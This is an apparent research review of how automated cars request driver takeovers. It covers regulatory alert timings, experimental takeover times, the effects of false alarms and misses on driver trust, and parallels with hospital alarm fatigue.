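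This example supports giving a reason in the alert, but only if the car can identify the reason correctly. Reconstruction error alone is not enough to identify one, and the β-VAE monitor described earlier can identify only causes that its designers labelled in advance. A wrong reason could be worse than none. If a car reports a dirty camera when the real problem is ice on the road, the driver may take over and keep going at the same speed.

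None of the experiments compared an alert that stated a reason with one that gave only a command, so they give only indirect evidence on this choice. In the study by Monsaingeon and colleagues, better knowledge of the automation's limits did not reliably lead to better driving. Peintner and colleagues found that extra information delayed a decision. Both results are compatible with giving the reason early, while the driver has time to read it, and giving only a short command when the driver has to act. A car approaching a fog bank might first show "visibility falling" beside an amber light, and later sound a chime with the words "brake and take the wheel".

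### How many seconds the rules allow

The table gives the main alert times, in seconds, from three sets of rules. The rules cover different situations and measure time from different events. The third set comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by car insurers. Its ratings can embarrass a manufacturer, but they are not law.

| | UN Regulation 157 (Level 3) | UN Regulation 171 (Level 2) | IIHS, full marks (Level 2) |
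|---|---|---|---|
| Time starts when | The car requests a takeover | The driver looks away | The driver stops paying attention |
| First alert | 0 | By 5 | By 10 |
| Stronger alert | By 4 | By 8 | By 20 |
| Command to take direct control | 0 | By 13 | None |
| Car begins to slow down or stop | Not before 10 | By 18 | By 35 |

The last row mixes a minimum with two maximums. At Level 3, the United Nations rules guarantee the driver at least ten seconds to respond, because the driver may have been watching a film. During that time the automation must keep driving. It may slow down, but it may stop only if the traffic requires it. If the driver still hasn't responded, it performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, switching on the hazard lights and stopping the car, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

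How early the request must come depends on whether the car knows about the problem in advance. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if the driver does nothing. The current version of the regulation, in force since January 2023, allows speeds of up to 130 km/h instead of the original 60. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared. The request must therefore come at least about 520 metres before the event, unless the car slows down first.

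For an unplanned event, the request must come as soon as the car detects it. The regulation's examples include bad weather and missing lane markings, which a generative monitor might detect. But the sensors of a car approved for 130 km/h need a range of only 150 metres, which the car covers in about four seconds at that speed. The rules therefore depend on the automation driving safely for ten more seconds after the request. That is reasonable when light fog has begun to degrade a network's driving, but not when the network is about to steer off the road.

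SelfOracle's best warning came six seconds before a failure, so a car that relied on it could crash before the ten seconds were over. The regulation lets the car start its stopping manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, but it defines a severe failure as a very rare fault in an essential component, such as a control unit. An unfamiliar image would probably not qualify. A manufacturer could instead slow the car as soon as the alarm sounds, or switch to a second controller that does not depend on the camera.

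At Level 2, most of the time limits in the regulations concern driver inattention. Besides the eyes-on requests in the table, UNECE requires the car to issue a hands-on request after the driver's hands have been off the wheel for five seconds, or ten if the driver is watching the road. If the hands stay off, the car must issue a stronger request with sound or vibration within another ten seconds. A car that has had to begin an emergency stop more than once because of an inattentive driver must keep the assistance off until the next journey. The "appropriate lead time" for an approaching system boundary has no set figure, but the car must notify the driver immediately when it detects that it has passed a boundary.

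The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, cites research that casts doubt on the five-second allowance for looking away. Its *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* describes a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The drivers in that study were steering for themselves, and long glances may be safer in a car that steers well. But a driver who looks away for five seconds at 70 miles an hour still travels 156 metres without watching the road.

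These times come from the original text of Regulation 171, which regulators have since amended twice. The first series of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) records as adopted, lets some cars omit hands-on requests and start manoeuvres themselves. The second series extends this by letting a car overtake without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on it elsewhere, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Norway's representative welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but warned that the changes could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs. A UN committee adopted the second series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), but governments have six months after notification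 to object, so it was not yet in force in early December.

### The IIHS ratings

IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) gives a car full marks for its reminders if it alerts an inattentive driver in two ways, such as by sight and sound, within 10 seconds. Within 20 seconds, the car must add a third kind of alert or begin to slow down. Seat belt tugs and brake pulses count as kinds of alert.

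If the driver still does not respond, the protocol says the car should call for help, prevent the driver from using the automation again during that drive, and begin to slow down within 35 seconds of when the driver stopped paying attention. Because drivers can learn to evade reminders, IIHS also straps a weight to the steering wheel to check whether the car mistakes it for a hand. Each test has three trials, and the worst one counts. A car with poor reminders can be rated no better than "marginal" overall, even if it does everything else perfectly.

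IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated one of 14 systems as acceptable, two as marginal and 11 as poor. When a test driver looked away while holding a phone-sized foam block, the Lexus Teammate system gave an audible and visual alert after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. One Nissan system gave its first two kinds of alert after about six seconds but did not pulse the brakes until about 21, just too late for full marks. Seven systems did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds. Only General Motors' system took all three emergency measures, and three systems took none.

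Some manufacturers were changing their software when IIHS published these ratings, so newer versions may behave differently. The tests also take place in daylight and exclude rain, snow and fog. They measure how a car responds to a driver who has stopped watching the road, but not how it warns that driver when its own steering becomes unreliable.

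## Do drivers take over when asked?

Drivers in experiments usually resume control when a car asks them to, and they take less than three seconds on average, well within the ten seconds that United Nations rules guarantee at Level 3. However, this average only measures when drivers first act, and they may not yet understand the road ahead. Most of the evidence also comes from simulator studies with alert volunteers who knew that a request might come.

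### Six steps from alert to manoeuvre

Suppose that a driver is watching a film when a takeover request sounds, because a broken-down lorry is blocking the lane. To avoid the lorry, the driver has to:

1. look up at the road
2. put both hands on the wheel
3. move a foot to the pedals
4. switch off the automation by steering, braking or pressing a button
5. understand that the lorry is stationary and in the way
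6. brake or change lanes in time

Drivers do not always follow this order. They might grab the wheel before looking up, or switch off the automation before noticing the lorry. Cameras and sensors can time every step except understanding, which researchers have to infer from questionnaires, eye movements or visible signs of surprise.

*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026), a synthesis of research on how drivers and automated cars interact, gives an example of a response that could mislead. A car approaching roadworks asks the driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the situation or may only have done as the car asked. For the same reason, Feng considers the first movement of the wheel or pedals an incomplete measure of readiness.

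Most researchers measure takeover time, which runs from the request until the driver takes control. Some end the measurement when the driver presses a button or touches the wheel. Others wait for deliberate steering or braking, often defined as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

Measured takeover time can more than double if it runs until the driver steers or uses a pedal, rather than until they switch off the automation. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (Peng, Chen and Chen, 2022), 30 people watched videos in a simulated automated car, which asked each of them to take over 18 times. They pressed the button to switch off the automation after an average of 3.12 seconds, then took another 3.89 seconds on average to steer or use a pedal, for a total of about 7 seconds.

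The second interval averaged 5.29 seconds when the car ahead kept a steady speed and drivers had little need to act, but only 2.73 seconds when that car braked hard, so a long interval was not always a dangerous delay. Peng and colleagues also found that fog with a visibility of 140 metres had no significant effect on either interval. But the car ahead was initially no more than about 90 metres away, so drivers could see it through the fog. The result may not apply to fog that hides the hazard.

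### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest meta-analysis of takeover times. It covers 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. The mean was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 70 miles an hour travels 85 metres. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they may have been able to respond sooner.

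The table shows how much takeover time differed between two conditions in the same experiment. The time budget is the time between the request and the collision or other limit.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
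| Looking at a hands-free task | +0.29 s |
| Able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of only a visual request | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer experiments. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

Averages also hide the slowest drivers, because takeover times have a long tail. Zhang and colleagues found that times tended to vary more in conditions where the average was higher. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If the logarithms of their times followed a bell curve, about 8% would take more than seven seconds, the time budget that researchers have tested most often, and about 1% would take more than ten. The situation was not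 urgent, so some drivers may have taken their time.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a systematic review of 100 articles, covers that experiment among many others. The review repeats the 2.72-second average without pooling the data again, and contrasts it with an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported. Manufacturers' test cars usually carry trained safety drivers whose job is to stay alert, and these drivers probably account for many of the short times. The difference therefore does not show that ordinary drivers respond faster in real cars.

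Liang and colleagues argue that a car should allow for more than the takeover time:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left after the driver takes over to make the manoeuvre safely. In ten studies that recommended a time budget, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds. SelfOracle's best warning of six seconds would leave a buffer of only 3.35 seconds after an average takeover. The ideal buffer may be longer than 6 seconds, because eight of the ten studies recommended a budget at least as long as the longest they had tested.

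A very early request also has disadvantages, because a driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a suitable buffer. This could work for a motorway exit on the car's map, but a camera monitor has no control over how early it can warn of fog.

### Why a fast takeover can be unsafe

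Less notice can make drivers act sooner but drive worse. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers took over after an average of 2.10 seconds when they had five seconds' notice, and 2.89 seconds when they had seven. They drove worse than people who had been driving manually. They left their lane or steered late, and some braked or swerved two to three times as hard.

A driver can achieve a short takeover time by braking hard without checking the mirrors, but this endangers the cars behind. If the request comes early enough, taking two seconds longer and checking the next lane may be a safer way to avoid the obstacle.

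The speed and quality of a takeover also seem to depend on different things. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 466 simulated takeovers by 57 people. Drivers who were more aware of their surroundings responded faster, particularly in reflexive actions. Takeover quality depended more on spare capacity, the difference between what a driver can handle and what the situation demands. A loud alert might therefore get a tired driver's hands onto the wheel quickly without helping them handle heavy traffic.

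### Takeovers in real traffic

Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023) tested 30 drivers on public roads in *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*. Each driver received four take-over requests, each after about five or six minutes of automated driving, during which they could do other things. Pipkorn (2022) explains in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* that a hidden person was driving the car during the automated periods. This let the researchers study how people respond to a highly capable system before one was available.

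Every driver switched off the automation within ten seconds of each request. In 38% of cases, the driver was already looking at the road when the request came. In 72%, the driver first looked at the instrument cluster (the display behind the steering wheel) before putting hands on the wheel, moving a foot to the accelerator and switching off the automation. The order and timing of these actions varied. Drivers' responses were more closely related to where they were looking when the request came than to how many requests they had already received.

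Many of the drivers looked at the instrument cluster before the road, perhaps to read the request or to check whether the automation was still on. Placing the message closer to the driver's view of the road might reduce this delay, but the experiment did not test that.

The result suggests that ten seconds is enough for most attentive drivers to switch off the automation. None of the 30 drivers in the experiment took longer, but with so few drivers, the true share who sometimes would could still be nearly 10%. The drives were also short, and a driver who switches off the automation in time may still fail to avoid a hazard.

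For up to 15 seconds after being asked to take over, drivers looked at the road ahead less than they did in ordinary manual driving, according to Pipkorn's thesis. A driver who switched off the automation after five seconds could therefore spend another ten in full control of the car while still looking at the road less than usual.

### Requests 18 and 9 seconds before a collision

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) tested whether drivers could also avoid a hazard (*It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*). On a Swedish test track, 48 Volvo employees followed another car for about 30 minutes. That car then swerved out of the lane, revealing a car-shaped balloon about three seconds ahead.

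Thirty-three participants rode in what they believed was an automated car, again with a hidden driver. The car gave 16 of them a takeover request 18 seconds before the collision and the other 17 a request 9 seconds before. The remaining 15 participants used adaptive cruise control, which managed the car's speed while they steered, and received no request.

Nobody crashed. Drivers in both automated groups took about the same time to look forward, put their hands on the wheel and switch off the automation, so those with 18 seconds' notice had more time left afterwards. They also braked earlier, in some cases before the car ahead had swerved. Drivers using cruise control responded slightly earlier than those with nine seconds' notice.

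The dashboard gave both groups the same six-second countdown for switching off the automation, so the drivers had the same reason to hurry. Their similar takeover times therefore may not conflict with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that drivers take longer when they have more time. A designer could use such a countdown to get drivers ready well before they reach the hazard.

Drivers given the earlier request may also have braked sooner because a curve in the road let them see the balloon car in advance. It was visible from about 11 to 8 seconds before the collision, then disappeared behind the car ahead. Drivers with 18 seconds' notice had about seven seconds to look up before it came into view, but the nine-second request sounded when only about one second of that view remained. An early warning in thick fog would not give drivers the same advantage.

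An experiment with roadworks also had encouraging results. In *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), 17 drivers steered through a course of traffic cones after 4.5 and 14 minutes of simulated automation. The request to take over came 9 to 11 seconds before the first cone. Nobody crashed, and drivers began steering at least as early as they had when driving manually, though their speed and acceleration were slightly higher. One takeover exceeded the six-second countdown but still ended safely. However, the drivers had already driven through the cones twice manually, so they knew what to expect.

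### Hazards that raise no alarm

Drivers did much worse when they received no request. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 Volvo employees supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly for 30 minutes. Another vehicle then swerved, revealing an obstacle, as in the later test with takeover requests. The obstacle was a balloon car for 30 drivers and a rubbish bag for 46. The automation neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

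The researchers had told all the drivers that they were responsible for supervising the car. Sixty had received classroom training with examples of when to intervene, such as when an object was in the lane. The car also reminded drivers when they looked away too often or for too long. These reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but some drivers still failed to act.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues analysed the same 76 drivers in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021). Thirty had been told to keep their hands on the wheel and were reminded if they let go for more than five seconds. They responded no earlier than the other 46, and the crash rates were similar. Some of the drivers who crashed had not put their hands on the wheel.

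Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, and about three-quarters said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act themselves. Among the drivers who avoided the obstacle, 74% had also expected the automation to act or been unsure whether it would, but most of them recognised in time that it would not. In terms of the six steps, the drivers who crashed had looked up but had not understood what they needed to do.

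Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. They gave these ratings after the event, so the crash may have influenced their answers. Their earlier behaviour provides some independent evidence. Crashing was associated with low attention to the road during the 30-minute drive, slow responses to reminders, and an unusually fixed gaze at the centre of the road. A camera that checks only whether the driver is looking ahead would wrongly classify that fixed gaze as good attention.

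These results suggest that drivers can't be relied on to catch the failures that a monitor misses. SelfOracle missed 23% of failures. If drivers failed to prevent a crash in 28% of those cases, about 6% of all failures would end in a crash, even if drivers responded perfectly to every alarm. The true figure could be quite different, since a car slowly drifting out of its lane may be easier or harder to notice than an obstacle. It would probably be higher at Level 3, where the driver may be watching a film.

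In the later experiment, none of the 33 drivers who received a takeover request crashed. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the request made clear that the driver was now responsible. This is plausible, but the drivers were in different experiments with different instructions. The 15 drivers using cruise control received no request but also avoided the balloon car, perhaps because they had been steering all along and did not expect the car to do it.

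### Can simulator results be trusted?

Most of the evidence on takeovers comes from simulators. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) point out in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* that 96% of the experiments in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues took place in simulators, and only five used a real car.

These experiments probably overstate how well drivers would take over on the road. The average session lasted about 51 minutes, including practice, and half lasted no more than 36, so drivers had little time to become drowsy. Many participants also took over several times. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over one second faster on their second attempt than on their first. In the experiment by Liang, Kästle and colleagues, each driver took over nine times, only 30 to 60 seconds after the start of each session. A real driver might go for weeks without a request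 and then receive one when half asleep.

Participants in a simulator also know that they cannot be hurt, and some experiments remove even the simulated danger. In *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance*, drivers had to brake in light fog, but the car braked by itself if they had not done so and a collision was less than two seconds away. Such an experiment can show whether people follow an instruction, but it is weak evidence of how they behave when their lives are at risk.

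Other features of simulator experiments may make drivers look worse. Many simulators don't reproduce the forces of braking and turning, and drivers may find it harder to judge whether a distant object is moving. They may also take more risks because a crash is harmless. Most simulator experiments issue the request when the hazard appears, so the time spent putting hands on the wheel leaves drivers less time to avoid it. Pipkorn and colleagues issued their requests before the hazard appeared, which may explain why automation had milder effects on the test track than in earlier simulator experiments. They could not tell how much of the difference was due to the earlier request and how much to driving a real car.

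Test tracks have limitations too. The participants in the Volvo experiments were company employees, and those who received takeover requests knew that one could come at any time. The only other traffic was the car ahead.

De Winter and colleagues also doubt that the usual emergency scenario is realistic. To give seven seconds' notice of an obstacle at 120 km/h, a car has to detect it 233 metres away. They argue that a car that can do this reliably should be able to brake by itself, so it is unclear why it would hand control to a distracted person. This objection is weaker when the car has detected a problem with its own steering network rather than an obstacle, because it may be able to tell that its driving has become unreliable without being able to work out a safe response. It could still slow down while it waits for the driver.

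They also note that 93% of the takeover times in the meta-analysis followed a request, but that people often have to act without one. In a study of 159,840 occasions on which test cars stopped driving themselves, the human initiated about three-quarters. A cautious safety driver may intervene before the system has any reason to ask, so these figures do not show that the car would have missed a hazard each time. But they suggest that researchers should pay more attention to takeovers without an alarm, like those Victor and colleagues studied.

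### Requests from a script or a learned monitor

In the experiments described here, researchers either set the time of the request in advance or tied it to a limit they had programmed. Liang, Kästle and colleagues always triggered it seven seconds before a collision, and in the test with the balloon car it came when 9 or 18 seconds' worth of distance remained. None of these experiments used a generative model's score to trigger the request.

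Drivers might respond differently to a request from such a monitor. In a scripted emergency, the driver looks up and soon sees a crashed vehicle or a blocked lane. A monitor that reacts to unfamiliar images may sound an alarm when the driver can see nothing wrong, and it could give anywhere from several seconds' warning to none. It would also often be wrong. More than two-thirds of SelfOracle's alarms were false at its looser setting.

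Researchers could measure the effect of false alarms by comparing two groups of drivers in a simulator. For the first group, a monitor's live score would trigger the takeover requests. The second group would receive scripted requests with the same lead times but no false alarms. If the first group took over more slowly or crashed more often, the difference would show how much drivers' success in earlier experiments depended on requests that were always right.

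## How do repeated and false alarms change the response?

People learn from experience how far to trust an alarm, and that trust affects what they do both when it sounds and when it is silent. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that this trust has two separate dimensions. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, such as taking the wheel after a takeover request, and reliance is relaxing because it is silent, such as reading a message.

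### Compliance and reliance

In Meyer's experiment, students used a warning indicator in a detection task that resembled controlling a production process. They partly adjusted to the indicator's accuracy, but kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment.

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer later analysed how people ought to respond to warnings. Compliance, or acting when the alarm sounds, should depend only on the share of alarms that are correct, which false alarms reduce. Reliance, or taking silence to mean that nothing is wrong, should depend only on how often that is true, which misses reduce.

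Drivers would notice false alarms much more often than missed failures. In the earlier precision example, failures occur in one minute out of 1,000, and the monitor catches 90% of them. A driver using that monitor would hear a false alarm about every 100 minutes but encounter a missed failure only about once every 167 hours. The driver would probably learn to relax when the monitor is silent and to doubt its alarms.

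Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the effects of false alarms and misses separately. In their study, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. The researchers told the last two groups which kind of error to expect.

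| Alarm | Failures with an alarm | False alarms | Response time | Detection (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 0.91 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |

The response times cover only failures that set off an alarm, or comparable failures for the group with no alarm. An alarm that missed some failures did not slow responses when it did sound. Students whose alarm gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond as students with a perfect alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge before pressing the key. They also detected failures less accurately than students with no alarm.

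Misses reduced reliance on the alarm, as Meyer's analysis predicts. Students with an alarm prone to misses watched the gauge closely enough to catch 95% of the failures the alarm missed, but they were less accurate with the joystick. Their average tracking error was 182, compared with 131 or less for the groups with a perfect alarm or no alarm.

The tracking error was 243 with the alarm prone to false alarms, even though this alarm never missed a failure and students could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded. The researchers measured tracking only before any failure or alarm in each trial, so the students must have been neglecting the joystick while the alarm was silent. They may have lost trust in the alarm, or they may have checked the gauge in advance so they could judge whether the next alarm was real.

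Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found a similar imbalance with systems that made both kinds of error. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3 after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". The researchers calculated how much evidence a student required before reporting the digit:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the share of targets reported and F is the false-alarm rate. Compliance is the drop in c after a red cue, compared with trials without cues, and reliance is the rise in c after a green one. A value of zero means that the student ignored the cue.

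Students complied with red cues about as much when green cues were right 75% of the time as when they were right 95% of the time. But when red cues were right only 75% of the time, students stopped relying on green cues, although 90% of those were correct. Dixon and colleagues had suggested that false alarms do more damage because people notice them more easily. That explanation is less convincing here because students saw a cue before every image and learned after each image whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any loss of trust makes them check for themselves.

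In a car, lower reliance on the monitor can be useful, because a driver who distrusts it and watches the road may catch the failures it misses. Level 2 drivers should be watching the road anyway, but at Level 3 the same distrust removes much of the benefit of automation.

### False alarms in driving experiments

Even a fairly accurate warning may not help drivers who are already watching the road. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed people short dashcam videos and asked them to respond to hazards as quickly as possible. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and 80% of the videos had warning beeps. Beeps half a second before the hazard began made responses about 0.4 seconds faster, and even beeps that came a tenth of a second late helped.

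In the second experiment, half the videos contained no hazard, and the beeps sometimes sounded during those too. The 48 drivers responded to hazards no faster with beeps than without, whether the beeps were right 80% or 50% of the time. False alarms are a plausible reason, but hazards were also less common than in the first experiment. The drivers had nothing else to do and located hazards with 93% accuracy, so the result may not apply to a driver looking at a phone.

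Misses did more harm than false alarms in a simulator experiment with takeover requests. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, had 60 drivers complete six drives of about 18 minutes, each with 15 events. Depending on the drive, the car handled 93%, 80% or 60% of the events correctly, and its errors were either all misses or all false alarms. Drivers took 0.41 seconds longer to respond in the next takeover after a miss and 0.14 seconds less after a false alarm, though the latter difference was not significant. They also trusted the car less after misses than after false alarms.

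The slower response after a miss does not fit the idea that misses do not affect compliance. The errors' different consequences may explain this. A false request required only a moment's effort, while after a miss drivers had to avoid an obstacle without help. Each drive also had at most six false alarms, compared with 32 in the gauge experiment. Song and Wolfe point out that several other driving studies that found little harm from false alarms used eight or fewer.

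Chen and Liu also show the danger of relying on a good system. When the car was 93% reliable and drivers were busy with a tablet, they took over after 4.5 seconds with a request and 6.1 seconds without one. Trust improved after correct warnings, but it never returned to the level of the most reliable drives. By contrast, *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) found that drivers' trust fell immediately after an automation failure and then recovered fully.

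### A correct request with a wrong reason

An alert can also lose trust by giving wrong information about a real event. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) tested this with 30 people in a simulated Level 3 car, where a small humanoid robot spoke the takeover requests. Half of the drivers received only accurate information from the robot. For the other half, one of every three pieces of information about an event was wrong (67% accuracy). These accuracy rates do not measure how often a takeover was necessary.

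Drivers who heard wrong information took 2.45 seconds to take over after the spoken request, compared with 1.54 seconds for the others. Taylor and colleagues suggest that they spent the extra time looking for confirmation on the road. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 28 metres in those extra 0.91 seconds.

The effect of wrong information on compliance depended on how much the robot explained. On the first drive, the robot explained what was happening and why, and accuracy made no significant difference to compliance. On the second, it said only what was happening unless the driver asked for more, and drivers who heard wrong information complied less often. Taylor and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations can create too much trust in an unreliable system. Explanations may also help by keeping drivers responsive to a necessary request when some of its details are wrong.

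The evidence for either interpretation is weak, because drivers refused only nine of 240 requests. The short messages also always came second, after one group had already heard errors for a whole drive. In addition, refusing was safe because the simulated car avoided the obstacle by itself.

### A month of Autopilot reminders

Drivers who respond quickly to every alert can still become less attentive. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a study by IIHS and MIT, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. After half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road, each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, and received 3,858 attention warnings.

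At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only by whether the driver turned the steering wheel slightly or used certain controls. The first reminder was a flashing blue light and a message on the central screen, with no sound. If the driver did not respond, the alerts grew stronger until the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The table shows how the warnings changed over the month. The rates are statistical estimates that allow for differences between drivers.

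| Week | First reminder only | Escalated | Lockouts | First reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalations per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 793 | 38 | 9 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 866 | 17 | 4 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1,023 | 8 | 2 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1,104 | 9 | 1 | 331 | 1.5 |

Drivers ended 98% of the warnings at the first stage, in about three seconds on average. Only 72 escalated, and 16 of those led to lockouts. From the first week to the fourth, escalations per mile fell by 64%, while first reminders rose by 26%. The system was improving if judged only by how drivers responded to the alerts.

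The cameras showed the drivers becoming less engaged. In the ten seconds on either side of a first reminder, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month. Time spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by 9 points, as did time spent on activities unrelated to driving. Drivers who let go of the wheel after a warning did so about a second sooner in the fourth week than in the first.

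Drivers can respond quickly to an alert while paying less attention to the road, because ending the alert does not require attention. The message told drivers to "apply slight turning force to steering wheel", which someone reading a phone can do without looking up. In 126 cases the driver used a knee or another part of the body. By responding promptly, a driver could avoid the louder alerts and the lockout, then return to the phone. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey similarly argues that drivers will do exactly what the system trains them to do.

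The reminder also drew drivers' eyes from the road. They looked at the road 77% of the time before a first reminder but only 56% during it, because they looked at the screen more. Many reminders were unnecessary by the system's own standard. In 52% of the first reminders with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

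The study does not show whether the drivers became more likely to crash. They had fewer long lapses of attention but more short ones, and the researchers examined only the seconds around each alert. The sample was small, one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and glance data were missing for about a third of the first reminders. However, a companion study of 29 people using Volvo's Pilot Assist also found more eating, grooming and use of electronics with the automation than without it, so the problem is not unique to Tesla.

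Takeover requests are harder to evade because the driver has to start driving. But if touching the wheel were enough to count as ready, drivers who got frequent requests could develop the same habit.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital staff have worked with frequent false alarms for much longer than drivers have. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond late, or not at all, after hearing too many alarms that do not matter. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 adults in intensive care over 31 days. Of the 2,558,760 alarms, 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day.

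Specially trained nurses checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. Some monitoring software had missed weak heartbeats that were visible in other recordings from the same patient. Even among 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

The share of false alarms depends heavily on how "false" is defined. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a week-long study in a children's intensive care unit, where staff classified 68% of 2,176 alarms as false. They attributed another 26% to their own handling of patients or equipment and considered only 5% significant. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research that counted 15.3% of alarms as false. An alarm can be accurate without being useful, for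 example when a brief drop in oxygen ends before anyone arrives.

In *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017) studied how quickly nurses in a children's hospital responded to monitor alarms. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*, they analyzed 551 hours of video of 38 nurses caring for 100 children. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms (0.4%) required action, and the median response time was 10.4 minutes after statistical adjustment.

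HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that the nurses still responded faster than this average, in 1.2 minutes, to alarms that signalled a potentially lethal heart rhythm. Nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 for those with more, and response times rose by 15% with each hour of a shift. These differences suggest that workload and tiredness affect the response, as well as distrust of the alarms. In another study of children's wards, reported in Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019), nurses did not respond to 67% of alarms, often because they judged that the child needed nothing further.

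Ignoring alarms is often reasonable, but it can be fatal. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites a US Food and Drug Administration report of 566 alarm-related deaths. That total does not separate deaths that resulted from alarm fatigue from those with other causes, such as a broken monitor.

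Hospitals can reduce alarms by adjusting the limits for each patient or by delaying the alarm to see whether a brief change corrects itself. But nurses might not adjust the limits because they are busy and already suffer from alarm fatigue, according to Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*.

*Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* reports a trial of a smartwatch that helped nurses decide which alarms to answer first. The median response time to alarms that required action fell from 8.1 minutes to 3.3, and the longest fell from 63 minutes to 26. The median number of alarms sounding also fell, from 11 to 3. Because the nurses had both fewer alarms and help with priorities, the trial cannot show which made them faster.

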